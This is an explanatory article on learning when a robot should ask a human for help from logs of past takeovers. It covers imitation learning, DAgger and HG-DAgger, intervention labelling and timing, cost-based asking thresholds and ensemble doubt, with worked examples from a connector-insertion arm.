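# Learning when a robot should ask for help from records of past human interventions

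## The decision a robot faces when it can ask for help

Robots that learn tasks from people often work with a person nearby. When a task starts to go wrong, the robot can carry on or ask that person for help. Research on when it should ask grew out of imitation learning, the branch of machine learning in which a robot learns from recorded human examples. Much of this research uses logs of when human supervisors expected trouble and took over from a robot, which give a rough guide to when a robot needs help.

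A robot arm on an assembly line might pick up a plastic connector and push it into a socket in a housing while an operator watches with a remote control. Most insertions go well, but sometimes the connector tilts in the gripper or catches on the rim of the socket, and the operator takes control, straightens it and hands control back to the arm. When the operator does this unprompted, it is a *takeover*. When the arm signals for someone to watch, advise or take control, it makes a *request*. Either can lead to an *intervention*, any stretch in which a person controls or redirects the arm. The *record* is the stored log of the arm's runs, including when people intervened and what they did. The aim is to use the record to learn an *asking rule*, a function that determines at each moment whether the arm continues or makes a request.

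### Why a robot that copies its teacher drifts

The arm already has one learned function, its *robot policy*, which turns what it senses (camera images, joint positions, the force at its wrist) into its next action. The most direct way to learn a policy is behaviour cloning. The operator performs the insertion a few hundred times by remote control while a computer records what the arm senses and what the operator does at each instant. Supervised learning then fits a function that predicts the operator's action from what the arm sensed. This can work well. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) cites a quadrotor that learned to fly down a forest trail from images taken by a hiker's head-high cameras, each labelled with the direction the hiker walked.

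The weakness of cloning showed up early, in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, where Pomerleau trained a small neural network to imitate a human driver steering a converted van. The driver kept to the middle of the road, so the training data didn't show how to get back there after straying. Pomerleau therefore shifted and rotated each camera image in software to make 14 extra views of the van in the wrong place, each with a corrected steering direction. This works for a flat road and a camera in a known position, but it would be much harder to simulate the forces on a connector that has jammed at an angle.

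*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows how quickly a policy's mistakes can accumulate. Suppose a task lasts T steps, and the policy picks a wrong action with probability ε at each step as long as it stays in the kind of situation the operator demonstrated. If one mistake had no effect on the next, the arm would make about Tε mistakes per run. But an early mistake can put the arm somewhere that no demonstration covered, and it may then go wrong at every remaining step. Each step has a chance of roughly ε of starting such a run of mistakes, and up to T steps may follow, so the worst case grows as T²ε. With ε at 0.001 and T at 100, the expected number of mistakes rises from 0.1 to as many as 10. This problem is an example of *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those in which it is used.

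For robots, the worst case is worse than quadratic. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that when actions are continuous, such as joint torques, a smooth and deterministic cloned policy can build up error that is exponential in the length of the task, even in a system that naturally damps out disturbances. Some techniques now common in robotics get around this result, including action chunking, where the policy commits to several actions at once, and diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from a random start. Sufficiently varied demonstrations also help. In unstable systems, though, they showed that no method that learns only from demonstrations can avoid the exponential growth. *Agentic-Teacher* (2026) notes that even the newest robot policies, vision-language-action models,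 which turn images and a written instruction into robot movements, can still reach unfamiliar states through accumulated control errors and fail there.

The standard answer is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced. It runs as a loop:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
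2. Let that policy act, and store the states it reaches, including the bad ones.
3. Have the expert label each of those states with the action the expert would have taken there.
4. Add the labels to all the earlier data, retrain on the lot, and go back to step 2.

In a racing game on a track with no barriers, Ross and colleagues found that a cloned driver did not improve with more data, because good laps are much alike. The driver trained with DAgger stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each. In a Super Mario game, the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned player got stuck against obstacles and had no example of how to get free. The player trained with DAgger reached those positions during training, received labels for them and learned to get free.

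In DAgger's guarantee, the extra cost grows in proportion to uTε, where ε is now the error rate on the states the robot itself reaches, and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the final cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If u is as large as T, DAgger loses its advantage over plain cloning. The size of u also matters for deciding when to ask, because a person's help is worth most while the situation is still recoverable. A tilted connector has a small u, since the operator can straighten it in a second or two, while a snapped pin has a large one.

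### Who decides when control changes hands

The Mario expert was a planning program, which can label any number of states. People find labeling awkward. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that a person whose suggested actions are never carried out gets no feedback from the machine, and that control that switches randomly between the person and the robot feels like a lag in the steering. Either problem can make the labels worse. Training this way also puts a partly trained policy in control of real hardware. In HG-DAgger, the person takes control when they see danger and keeps it until the robot is safe again.

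That arrangement is *human-gated*, meaning that the person decides when control passes between person and robot. In a *robot-gated* arrangement, the robot decides. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) describe the drawbacks of each in *ThriftyDAgger*, which presents a method for robots to ask for help based on novelty and risk. Under human-gated control, a person must watch the robot continuously, so one person cannot supervise many robots. The person must also notice problems in time, and Kelly and colleagues concede that their method does not suit settings where an expert cannot recognise danger and react quickly.

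Robot-gated control frees the operator for other work but interrupts that work when the robot needs help. Hoque and colleagues measure the burden on the operator as the number of switches to human control multiplied by the time each one takes, including the delay in switching over and back and the time the person spends in control. If the arm makes three requests in a run, and each takes 20 time steps of switching and 40 of hands-on work, the burden is 180 steps. The formula omits time spent watching the robot, which is reasonable when nobody has to watch. It would badly understate the burden of human-gated control, where watching is most of the work.

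The switch to robot gating also removes a safeguard. An operator who is watching may notice a danger that the arm's own software cannot detect, but once the operator turns to other work, the asking rule has to catch it. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) give an example from a driving simulator. The car in front turned sharply and the human supervisor judged that an intervention was necessary, but a rule based on disagreement among several copies of the policy did not request one. Later, the same kind of rule requested help on a bend that the car was handling correctly. Cai and colleagues picked these moments to motivate their own method, so the examples show that such mismatches happen but not how often.

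### When a request is worth its price

Suppose the arm is about to push. If it continues alone, the expected cost is its chance of failure times the cost of a failure. If it asks, it pays the cost of asking, and some chance of failure remains even with help. Asking is the cheaper choice when

$$(p_{\text{alone}} - p_{\text{help}}) \times C_{\text{failure}} > C_{\text{asking}}$$

where the two *p*'s are the chances of failure without and with help. Say a ruined housing costs 200 minutes of production, an interruption costs the operator 1 minute, and with the operator's help the insertion still fails 1% of the time. Asking then costs 1 + 0.01 × 200 = 3 minutes on average. Continuing costs 200 times the arm's own chance of failure, which passes 3 minutes once that chance passes 1.5%.

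So the arm should ask even when it would succeed 98 times in 100. This standard is hard to learn from data, because an arm with a 1% chance of failure should not ask and one with a 2% chance should, yet over 300 insertions they would fail about three times and six times, which is hardly enough to tell them apart. The threshold also depends on how long an interruption takes and how much the operator's help reduces the chance of failure. If an interruption takes 10 minutes, the arm should ask only when its chance of failure exceeds 6%. If help only brings the chance of failure down to 5%, the threshold is 5.5%, and if the operator would do no better than the arm, it should not ask, however serious the failure.

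Pathak and Krishna (2026) study a similar comparison in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* and trace it to Howard's idea of the value of information. Their simulated robot has already failed once and must either act on its own diagnosis of the cause or ask a person. The right repair carries a penalty of 1, a wrong one adds 10, and a question carries a penalty of 3; the person answers correctly 80% of the time. Under these conditions, the robot should ask whenever its diagnoses are right less than about 59% of the time. That threshold rises to 82% if the penalty for asking is 1, and the robot should never ask if the penalty is 10. Pathak and Krishna then gave the choice to modestly sized open vision-language models (7 to 16 billion parameters), and how often the models asked did not track a fourfold change in the penalty for asking. They conclude that designers should base the decision on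 measured accuracy and stated penalties, not on the model's own confidence.

A plausible rule of thumb can also fail the comparison. In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) had a low-cost arm move a cube into a tray and back for 51 minutes. They compared a rule that made the arm call for help only when the cube was out of reach with one that also made it call after two failures in a row. With the second rule, the arm asked for help twice as often per success, with no gain in results. This may be because a recent failure was no sign that the arm's chances had dropped. In the logs, attempts to place the cube straight after a failed one succeeded 8 times out of 13, about as often as other attempts. Five sessions are little evidence, however, and most of the extra human time was spent on cubes that the arm had knocked out of reach.

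The comparison simplifies the problem by treating each decision as a single choice. A robot arm loses little by waiting if it can ask equally well a second later, but it cannot put off the decision when it is about to apply full force. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) warns that frequent requests wear operators out and that late ones can leave a failure nobody can undo.

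### What an asking rule can predict

An asking rule has to predict a proxy for the two chances of failure, because no sensor can measure them directly. Methods differ mainly in which proxy they use.

One option is for the robot to ask for help when it predicts that a person would take over. The records already show when people took over, so they can serve as training labels. Cai and colleagues base their rule on this idea, using a score that rises as the robot's action differs more from the human's. A rule trained this way also reproduces the operator's habits, such as taking over out of nervousness when the real chance of failure is half a percent, or missing problems when tired.

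Predicting failure comes closer to the comparison because it estimates *p*<sub>alone</sub> directly. In *Asking for Help* (2023), a model estimates the value of the robot's current state, and the robot stops and asks when that value stays below a set level for more than a set number of camera frames. Takeovers make this estimate difficult to learn, because when the operator takes control in time, nobody finds out whether the robot would have failed.

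A rule can instead estimate whether the situation is new, meaning far from anything in the training data. This requires no examples of failures or takeovers. But novelty is an unreliable sign of risk. A tray in a new colour is harmless, and the arm is most likely to slip in the last few millimetres of a tight insertion, even though the training data covers that stage well. Hoque and colleagues therefore add a separate estimate of risk.

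The remaining target is the whole difference *p*<sub>alone</sub> − *p*<sub>help</sub>, which shows whether help would improve the outcome. Jiang and colleagues train for this target, arguing that earlier methods treated human help as uniformly useful when its usefulness varies with the person and the situation. Learning to defer, a method from classification, makes a similar comparison between a model and a human expert. If the factory has moulded a socket too narrow, the arm will fail with or without the operator's guidance. A rule that predicts the benefit of guidance would avoid the request that a failure predictor would trigger.

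### Hazards missing from the record

Suppose a new supplier's housings have hairline cracks and split under ordinary insertion force. Every intervention in the record concerned a tilted or jammed connector, so the cracked housing is a *novel hazard*, a kind of danger that no recorded intervention involved. A novel hazard need not look unusual. If the camera cannot resolve the crack, the scene looks like hundreds of past successes, and a rule that works from images would probably estimate the chance of failure at well under 1.5%. A colleague's hand in the fixture would also be a novel hazard, but it would be visible in the image.

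The rule can therefore catch only problems that show up in the sensor readings it uses. Pathak and Krishna simulated objects slipping from a gripper because of a weak grip, extra weight or low friction. An image taken before the attempt gave a classifier no information about the cause, as expected, since these properties do not show until contact. Classification from force and gripper readings taken during the attempt was correct 99% of the time.

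In this example, failing to ask can waste much more time than asking unnecessarily. If the true chance of cracking a housing is 30%, continuing loses 60 minutes on average and asking loses 3, assuming the operator can still bring the risk down to 1%. A *missed request*, a moment when the arm needed help and the asking rule did not request it, therefore wastes 57 minutes on average. A *false alarm*, a request made when the arm would have managed alone, wastes about 1. An operator should therefore accept dozens of false alarms to avoid one such miss. However, the record contains no cracked housings, so the rule cannot learn from it to ask about them, and we cannot use it to check whether the rule would ask or to estimate how many of those alarms would be useful.

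## Recording takeovers and turning them into labels

Before fitting a rule for when the arm should ask for help, developers have to decide what to log and which logged moments to label as ones when the arm needed help. Logging mostly requires being careful. Labelling is harder because a takeover shows when a person acted, and the trouble usually began earlier.

### What the log has to store

At each time step, the log needs to record what the arm sensed, the action its policy proposed, the action the arm carried out, and whether the policy or the operator was in control. It also needs to record when the operator took control and handed it back, and how the run ended. The proposed and executed actions differ during an intervention, so a log with only the executed action cannot show what the policy was about to do.

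*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, recommends separate labels for whether the recording is sound, whether the task succeeded and who had control. A run can fail because the camera froze or because the robot dropped a cup, but only the dropped cup shows anything about the robot's behaviour. The survey also advises splitting each run into the stretches before, during and after an intervention, so that nobody credits the policy with the person's corrections.

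The most reliable way to log who has control is to record the state of the switch that transfers it. In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot hand using a foot pedal that passes control to the operator, and they logged the pedal's position at each step directly as a label. A word or two about why the operator pressed the pedal is also worth collecting. Without it, the log doesn't show whether the operator was worried about a tilted connector or a colleague's hand, so it can't show which hazards are novel.

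### How Sirius uses the timing of takeovers

Sirius turns such a log into training data for a robot policy. In *Robot Learning on the Job*, Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022) clone a first policy from 30 to 80 demonstrations, depending on the task. The robot then works while an operator watches constantly and takes over when it has acted poorly or looks about to. Meanwhile, a computer trains the next policy on all the data collected so far, and that policy replaces the old one for the next round. The experiments had three rounds, each lasting until the new intervention data came to a third of the original demonstration data.

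Sirius sorts every recorded step into one of four classes: demonstration, intervention, pre-intervention (the robot's own actions just before a takeover) and robot (the rest of its actions). It then trains the policy by weighted behaviour cloning, in which some steps count for more than others. The weight of a step in class *c* is

$$w(c) = \frac{P^*(c)}{P(c)}$$

where *P*(*c*) is the share of the record that the class makes up and *P*\*(*c*) is the share the designers want it to have. Liu and colleagues set the target at one half for interventions and zero for pre-intervention steps. Demonstrations keep their actual share, and ordinary robot steps make up the remainder.

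Suppose a record consists of 10% demonstrations, 10% interventions, 5% pre-intervention steps and 75% ordinary robot steps. Each intervention step gets a weight of 5, each demonstration step 1, each ordinary robot step about 0.53 and each pre-intervention step 0. Interventions are weighted most heavily because they show how to get through the hardest parts of the task, and pre-intervention steps are excluded because the robot's actions just before a takeover were probably the mistakes that prompted it.

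The pre-intervention window is 15 actions long for every takeover, because Liu and colleagues observed that their operator took about 2 seconds to react, roughly the time the robot needs for 15 actions.

Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on two simulated tasks, fitting a nut over a column and hanging a tool on a hook, and on two real ones, fitting gears onto shafts and packing coffee pods. After three rounds, it had the best policy on all four. They report that it improved the success rate over earlier methods by 8% in simulation and 27% on hardware. The closest competitor, Intervention Weighted Regression, also gives interventions extra weight but treats all other data the same. The simulated results come from three training runs per method, with 100 trials at each checkpoint. The hardware results are less certain because they come from one training run per method and 32 trials.

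The share of steps under human control also fell from round to round. The policy got worse when Liu and colleagues removed the special treatment of any one class, and when they set the target share of interventions above or below one half. They suggest that a higher share leaves too little variety in the training data.

Sirius uses the timing of past takeovers to weight the training data, but it has no rule for when the robot should ask for help, and it doesn't predict whether the operator is about to step in while the robot is working. The operator therefore has to keep watching, a burden that a runtime monitor later built on Sirius tries to reduce. This watching also produces the labels, so far fewer takeovers would be recorded if the robot asked for help and the operator turned to other work.

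The same four classes could still help train an asking rule. The pre-intervention steps, which Sirius discards as bad examples of how to act, are the most obvious examples in the record of when to ask. Ordinary robot steps are examples of when not to ask, so an asking rule needs plenty of them. Liu and colleagues capped the memory at 500 runs, which was 15% of the data for one simulated task and 30% for the other. The policy did at least as well as with all the data, provided they discarded the runs with the fewest interventions first. Discarding those runs would be risky for an asking rule, because it removes examples of when not to ask.

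### One second on a 10 Hz log

Suppose the connector arm logs ten frames a second and a run takes 12 seconds, giving frames 0 to 119. The connector catches on the rim of the socket at frame 52. The operator needs one second to notice and react, takes control at frame 62, straightens the connector and hands control back at frame 90. The arm then finishes the insertion.

The simplest labelling marks a frame as "help needed" whenever the operator was in control, which gives frames 62 to 89. These labels are no use for learning when to ask for help, because the robot only makes that decision while the arm is in control. All 92 frames in which the arm was in control are labelled "fine", including the ten in which it was jamming the connector against the rim. Allowing for the one-second delay changes frames 52 to 61 to "help needed", and these are the only frames in the run that show the arm in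 trouble while it was in control.

The correction depends on knowing the operator's delay. The table shows what goes wrong if we always move the label back by one second but the actual delay was different. The takeover is still at frame 62.

| Actual delay | Trouble began | Wrongly marked "help needed" | Wrongly marked "fine" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | Frame 57 | 52–56 | None |
| 1 s | Frame 52 | None | None |
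| 2 s | Frame 42 | None | 42–51 |
| 3 s | Frame 32 | None | 32–51 |

A longer window can instead label good frames as trouble. If the delay was one second and we used a two-second window, as in Sirius, we would label ten frames of ordinary pushing as trouble. This does little harm in Sirius, which only drops those ten frames from the policy's training, but an asking rule would learn to raise false alarms during ordinary pushing.

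Even a perfect estimate of when trouble began is not enough to decide when the arm should ask for help. If the operator also needs a second to respond to a request, asking at frame 52 brings help at frame 62, the same frame as the original takeover. To get help a second earlier, the arm would have to ask at frame 42, before the connector caught. This could work if the connector was already tilting in the gripper. But if the earlier frames showed no sign of trouble, labelling them "help needed" would only add noise.

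Delays vary from one takeover to the next. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, note that operators get distracted, that some errors only become visible once they have built up, and that people who have come to trust a policy wait to see whether it will recover. If trust grows as the policy improves, a window measured in the first week will probably be too short a month later. When Zhu and colleagues used a long fixed window, marking all 30 steps before each takeover as bad, the resulting policies performed poorly. They attribute this to the window mixing good and bad steps.

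Their alternative is to ask the operator afterwards how late each takeover was, on a scale of four levels:

1. The robot had made a minor mistake.
2. It would have crashed within ten steps, or had slowed down badly or missed a clear opportunity.
3. It needed rescuing immediately.
4. It was too late to prevent the failure.

A model then learns a cost for each step by comparing 30-step stretches of the record. A stretch that ended in a takeover should have a higher total cost than one that did not, as long as the operator was at least as tolerant of errors in the first stretch as in the second. Over many comparisons, the model can learn which steps in a stretch led to the takeover.

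In simulated highway driving with human operators, a policy trained with these costs crashed or left its proper course in 34% of runs, against 85% for HG-DAgger. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the ratings with the lateness that operators were supposed to aim for, the figure rose to 58%. They also trained HG-DAgger on equal amounts of prompt and late intervention data for a simulated humanoid, and the late data led to about three times as many early terminations. Zhu and colleagues tested robot policies and did not train an asking rule, but late labels would probably do at least as much harm to an asking rule, because its purpose is to get the timing right.

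### Why a person takes over

A takeover label also depends on who was watching. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people supervised a simulated robot exploring tunnels. Everyone saw the same recorded run until they stepped in, so differences in timing came from the people. Novices stepped in earlier than intermediate and experienced operators, who gave the robot more time to recover. One experienced participant said after intervening that the robot would probably have corrected itself. Only five participants counted as experienced, so the study is weak evidence of how experts behave, but it shows that the same robot behaviour can produce different labels.

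Korkmaz and Bıyık tried to model the decision itself. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025), short for Model-based Intervention Learning, treats a takeover as a comparison between what the operator would do and what the operator expects the robot to do:

$$P(\text{takeover}) = \Phi\big(Q(s, a_{\text{human}}) - \mathbb{E}[Q(s, a_{\text{robot}})] - c\big)$$

Here *Q* measures how well the task is likely to go after an action in situation *s*, the expectation covers the actions the operator thinks the robot might take, and *c* is the effort of stepping in. The function Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the result into a probability, with zero corresponding to 50%. (The full model also averages over the actions the operator might choose.)

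Suppose the arm is about to snap a pin, the operator's action is better than the robot's by 2 units, and the cost of stepping in, *c*, is 1. The chance of a takeover is then 84%. If the arm is only about to scratch the housing and the gap is 0.5, the chance is 31%. If the arm is about to snap the pin but the remote control is across the room, which raises *c* to 3, the chance is 16%. The same danger can therefore appear in one record and be missing from another because of where someone left the controls. Korkmaz and Bıyık set *c* by hand for each task, so their method does not learn it from the data.

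Korkmaz and Bıyık train the robot policy together with a model of what the operator expects, so that the predicted takeovers match the record. They also treat moments without a takeover as evidence that the robot's actions were good enough. In a study with ten people and a robot arm fitting an octagonal block into a hole, the model predicted takeovers better than both an ordinary neural network trained on earlier rounds and a rule that always predicted no takeover. They acknowledge that the model considers only the current situation, whereas people often wait to see what happens, and that it assumes the operator has an accurate idea of what the robot will do.

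*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) disputes models that depend on a single moment. Eight people supervised a simulated arm on three tasks while it learned, producing 24 runs and about 200,000 recorded steps. Teegavarapu and colleagues examined the takeovers using a separately trained value function, which estimates how close the arm is to success. The quality of the arm's current action was almost the same whether or not the person stepped in, but people tended to take over after the estimated value had recently levelled off or fallen.

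Their own model therefore gives a higher chance of a takeover when

$$V(s_t) - V(s_{t-k}) < \delta$$

where *V* is the estimated value of a situation, *k* is the number of steps to look back and δ is the least progress that the person will accept. On held-out data this model caught 61% of intervention steps, compared with 45% for a model based on the quality of the current action. Only 17.5% of the steps it flagged were real interventions, though, so more than four out of five were false positives. This was still about twice as good as guessing at random.

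The finding may not carry over to all work with robots. The participants were told to step in when they judged the arm to be failing or making too little progress, which may have encouraged them to watch for stalling. They also had no real equipment to protect. An operator standing next to an expensive machine might well act on the first sign of danger, before progress stalls.

However, participants in the study of help requests by Jiang and colleagues also stepped in mainly when the robot stopped, slowed down or went back over explored ground. If operators mostly respond to lack of progress, the record will contain little information about hazards that leave the robot moving normally. For example, an arm pushing a connector into a cracked housing keeps making progress until the housing splits. An operator watching for stalls would not take over, and a method like MILE would count the lack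 of intervention as mild approval.

An operator may take over because of something the robot's sensors didn't capture, such as a creaking housing or a colleague approaching from outside the camera's view. The resulting label is correct, but the recorded images look ordinary and contain nothing that explains it. A model trained only on those images may treat the takeover as noise or associate it with an irrelevant detail, such as the position of a shadow.

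Designers can make labels more consistent by giving operators a rule for when to take over. Yin and colleagues had a single operator take over only when the robot hand was about to leave its workspace or drop the object. They still kept predicted takeovers out of their estimate of the task's value, reasoning that these predictions describe the operator's behaviour rather than harm to the task. A strict rule also limits what the record covers, because an operator who follows it never takes over for any other reason.

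### What would have happened without the takeover

When an operator takes over, the record can't show whether the arm would have failed alone, so the recorded outcome reflects what the arm and operator did together. In the Sirius experiments, the operator and arm together completed every task, so the deployment data contained no failed runs. Liu and colleagues found that offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded outcomes, performed poorly on this kind of data.

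A stretch without takeovers is also weak evidence that the arm needed no help. With the costs used earlier, the arm should ask once its chance of failure passes 1.5%. An arm with a 2% chance of failure on each insertion still has a 36% chance of completing 50 in a row. All 50 would then go into the record as cases where it needed no help, although it should have asked every time.

A takeover also doesn't show that the help was useful. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that 30% of intervention segments moved the arm further from success, as judged by their value function. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues ran their simulation forward from each intervention and compared the result with the robot continuing alone. Help from experienced and intermediate operators increased the area explored on average, but help from novices made no significant difference. In one of the four scenarios, the robot did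 better alone.

Waymo, which operates driverless cars, has used simulation on a much larger scale to estimate what would have happened if a driver had not taken over. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, examined 6.1 million miles driven in the Phoenix area in 2019 with a trained safety driver at the wheel. Whenever the driver took over, the researchers loaded the car's position, speed and sensor recordings into a simulator and ran the same version of the driving software for a few more seconds. They checked whether the simulated car would have overlapped with any other road user's recorded path.

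An overlap does not prove that a collision would have happened, because other people might have reacted differently. Suppose the software slows down for a pedestrian near a crossing, but the safety driver sees that the pedestrian is not going to cross, takes over and maintains speed. In the recording, the car behind has no reason to brake, so it appears to run into the slower simulated car. In such cases, Schwall and colleagues replaced the recorded movement with a model of how a human driver would brake or swerve.

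More than 99.9% of the takeovers led to no contact in simulation. The analysis produced 29 simulated contacts, two of which were real collisions that would have been somewhat worse without the driver's action. Five of the 29 were severe enough that an airbag would probably have opened. Only a tiny fraction of the takeovers were for safety reasons, so the 99.9% figure does not measure how often safety drivers were wrong. But using every takeover as a "help needed" label would mean training mostly on events that had nothing to do with a collision.

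Schwall and colleagues describe the simulations as "informative, but not definitive". Their model of other drivers gives one response to each situation, but real drivers' reaction times vary, and a fraction of a second can decide whether two cars touch. The method also works best over a few seconds in which the main uncertainty is how people will move. For the connector arm, the outcome depends on friction and on how much force the plastic can take, and a simulator would predict a cracked housing only if someone had built cracking into the model.

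The more direct solution is to let the robot continue where failure does little harm. Zhu and colleagues added simulated driving runs with no supervisor to their training data, and the rate of crashes and other early terminations fell from 50% to 34%. A factory could similarly use scrap housings to learn how often the arm frees a jammed connector by itself, but it could not safely test what happens when a person's hand is in the fixture.

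## Setting an asking threshold from the moments of takeover

A robot can compute how unsure its policy is and ask for help when that score passes a threshold. A record of past takeovers can supply the threshold, even if nobody has labeled the record's frames. Kelly and colleagues introduced this use of takeovers in 2018 with HG-DAgger, where the score is called *doubt*.

### How HG-DAgger arrives at its threshold

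The policy in HG-DAgger is an ensemble, a set of neural networks that learn the same task separately. They tend to agree where training data is plentiful and to differ where it is scarce. After cloning a first version from demonstrations, HG-DAgger repeats these steps:

1. The policy controls the robot while a person watches.
2. The person takes over when the robot seems to have entered an unsafe state, and a computer logs the policy's doubt at that moment.
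3. The person steers back to safety, and the computer stores what the policy sensed and what the person did at each step.
4. The person hands back control.
5. At the end of the round, the computer adds the new examples to all the earlier ones and retrains the policy.

The action that the robot carries out at time *t* is therefore

$$\pi(x_t) = g(x_t)\,\pi_H(x_t) + \big(1 - g(x_t)\big)\,\pi_N(o_t)$$

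where π<sub>H</sub> is the person's choice, π<sub>N</sub> is the policy's choice, and *g* is 1 while the person has control and 0 otherwise. The new labels come only from stretches where *g* is 1, so the person felt the effect of every action that the policy learns from. The person responds to the full situation *x*, but the policy receives only an observation *o* of it.

To measure doubt, the computer takes the covariance matrix *C* of the networks' proposed actions. Its diagonal holds the variance of each part of the action, and doubt is the length of that diagonal:

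$$d(o_t) = \lVert \mathrm{diag}(C_t) \rVert_2$$

Suppose the connector arm's networks output a sideways movement and a pushing speed, with variances of 0.3 and 0.4. The doubt is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. This number depends on the units. Giving the speed in millimetres per second instead of centimetres per second would multiply its variance by 100, so a threshold set for one robot means little on another.

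HG-DAgger sets the threshold τ to the mean of the last quarter of the log. With *N* takeovers, where *N* is a multiple of four and *d<sub>i</sub>* is the doubt at takeover *i*,

$$\tau = \frac{4}{N}\sum_{i=3N/4+1}^{N} d_i$$

Kelly and colleagues use only the late takeovers because the policies running then closely resembled the final one. A policy's doubt usually shrinks as training data accumulates, so including early takeovers would set the threshold too high. In *WISER-RL* (2026), where the robot hands over to an AI model instead of a person, typical disagreement among the policy's sampled actions fell from about 0.8 in the first round to 0.6 in the ninth. A threshold of 0.8 might have worked at the start but would have produced few requests by the end.

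The drawback is that late takeovers are scarce. In HG-DAgger's final round, the policy avoided trouble so well that the person supplied fewer labels than planned. The last quarter of a log may contain only a few entries, or include entries from earlier policies that were noticeably worse.

Running the final ensemble on the stored observations from every takeover would probably set the threshold too low and cause needless requests. The ensemble has trained on the recoveries that began at those moments, so its doubt there would probably be lower than in equally dangerous situations it hasn't trained on. Holding some takeovers out of training would avoid this but would produce a worse policy.

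### Thresholds that do not use takeovers

Chernova and Veloso (2009), in *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, had already built a robot-gated method with two kinds of threshold. Their learner asks for a demonstration when the current situation is too far from any earlier example, or when its confidence in its chosen action is too low. They set the distance threshold at three times the average distance between neighbouring examples, a multiple they chose by hand. The computer sets a separate confidence threshold for each boundary between actions by testing the policy on demonstrations held out of training and averaging the policy's confidence over the ones it got wrong.

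In a highway driving simulator, these computed limits worked better than the best single limit the researchers could find by hand. With the hand-set limit, the learner needed 1,008 demonstrations before it stopped asking, and it then spent 3.8% of its time in contact with other cars. With the computed limits, it needed 504 demonstrations and spent 1.9% of its time in contact. The collisions disappeared only when the teacher could also correct mistakes unasked, and these corrections made up 73% of the last 100 demonstrations. By then the learner was confident nearly everywhere, including in situations where it still drove into other cars. These results come from one teacher, who was also one of the researchers.

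HG-DAgger takes its measure of doubt from *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018), which lets the learner act only if its doubt is below one limit and its action differs from the expert's by less than another. The comparison with the expert works only in training, because no expert action is available afterwards. The doubt limit was the more useful of the two, because a poorly trained policy sometimes agrees with the expert by chance in dangerous places.

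Menda and colleagues fixed both limits in advance and acknowledge that they offer no method for choosing them. They used a doubt limit of 0.001 for one test with a simulated pendulum and limits from 0.02 to 0.5 for a simulated running robot, so a value that suits one task is a poor guide for another. Researchers still set limits by hand. In *REALM* (2025), the comparison method gives control to a person when the variance of the robot's actions exceeds 0.3, a value found by trial.

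Takeovers offer a better starting point because they show how doubtful the policy was when a person actually thought it needed help.

### What the driving tests measured

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a car weaving between stationary cars on a two-lane, one-way road. The stationary cars were about 30 metres apart, with exact spacing and lanes chosen at random. They trained the first policy on 10,000 labelled actions, then added about 2,000 more in each of five further rounds.

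To test the threshold, they started the final policy in simulation from states above and below it. All the starts were at low speed, close behind stationary cars and within 15 degrees of straight ahead.

| Doubt at the start | Collisions per 1,000 m | Road departures per 1,000 m | Average departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| At or below τ | 0.607 | 0.607 | 1.6 s |
| Above τ | 7.533 | 12.092 | 3.7 s |

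Collisions were about 12 times as frequent from the doubtful starts, and road departures about 20 times as frequent, so doubt was clearly linked to danger. However, the starting positions ranged up to 6 metres either side of the middle of a road only 6 metres wide. Some of the doubtful starts may already have been off the road, which would make the gap in departures less impressive.

They also checked whether a different threshold would have done better. For 40 random obstacle layouts, they mapped the doubt at points around the car and counted how often a given threshold separated free road from points inside an obstacle or off the road. The learned threshold was close to the best value on every measure they used. A somewhat higher threshold marked dangerous areas as safe, and a lower one marked safe road as dangerous. This is a fairly easy test for doubt, because the training data would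 contain almost no driving from positions that overlap a parked car. It also reveals little about whether the car asks for help in time because, as they note, a car can be on free road and already unable to avoid a crash.

The on-vehicle test compared policies, not thresholds. A real car drove among simulated obstacles in five layouts while a safety driver monitored it. The HG-DAgger policy had no collisions or road departures, the DAgger policy had one collision and one departure, and the cloned policy had one collision and six departures. Each policy drove for only about a kilometre, so zero collisions is compatible with a true rate of up to about three per kilometre. Kelly and colleagues treat the result only as a sign that the method deserves more testing on real vehicles.

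These experiments used the threshold to assess the finished policy. Passing it never triggered a request for help, and the experiments left switching to a more cautious controller for future work. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, a survey of methods for judging robot behaviour, write that the threshold lets the trained policy flag comparable states on its own. That inference is reasonable, but a different experiment would be needed to show that the flags are early and rare enough to be useful.

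Others have used ensemble disagreement to trigger requests but set the threshold in other ways. In *MoE-DAgger*, Heo, Yang and colleagues (2026) replayed such a rule on 100 recorded runs of a robot arm pushing a cube, 65 of which had failed. They set the threshold so that the rule triggered requests in 30 runs. In 19 of these, the run had failed and the first request came during the period when they judged help to be relevant. In five, the run had failed but the first request came at the wrong time, and in the other six the robot had succeeded without help. The replay cannot show whether a person would have rescued the 19 runs.

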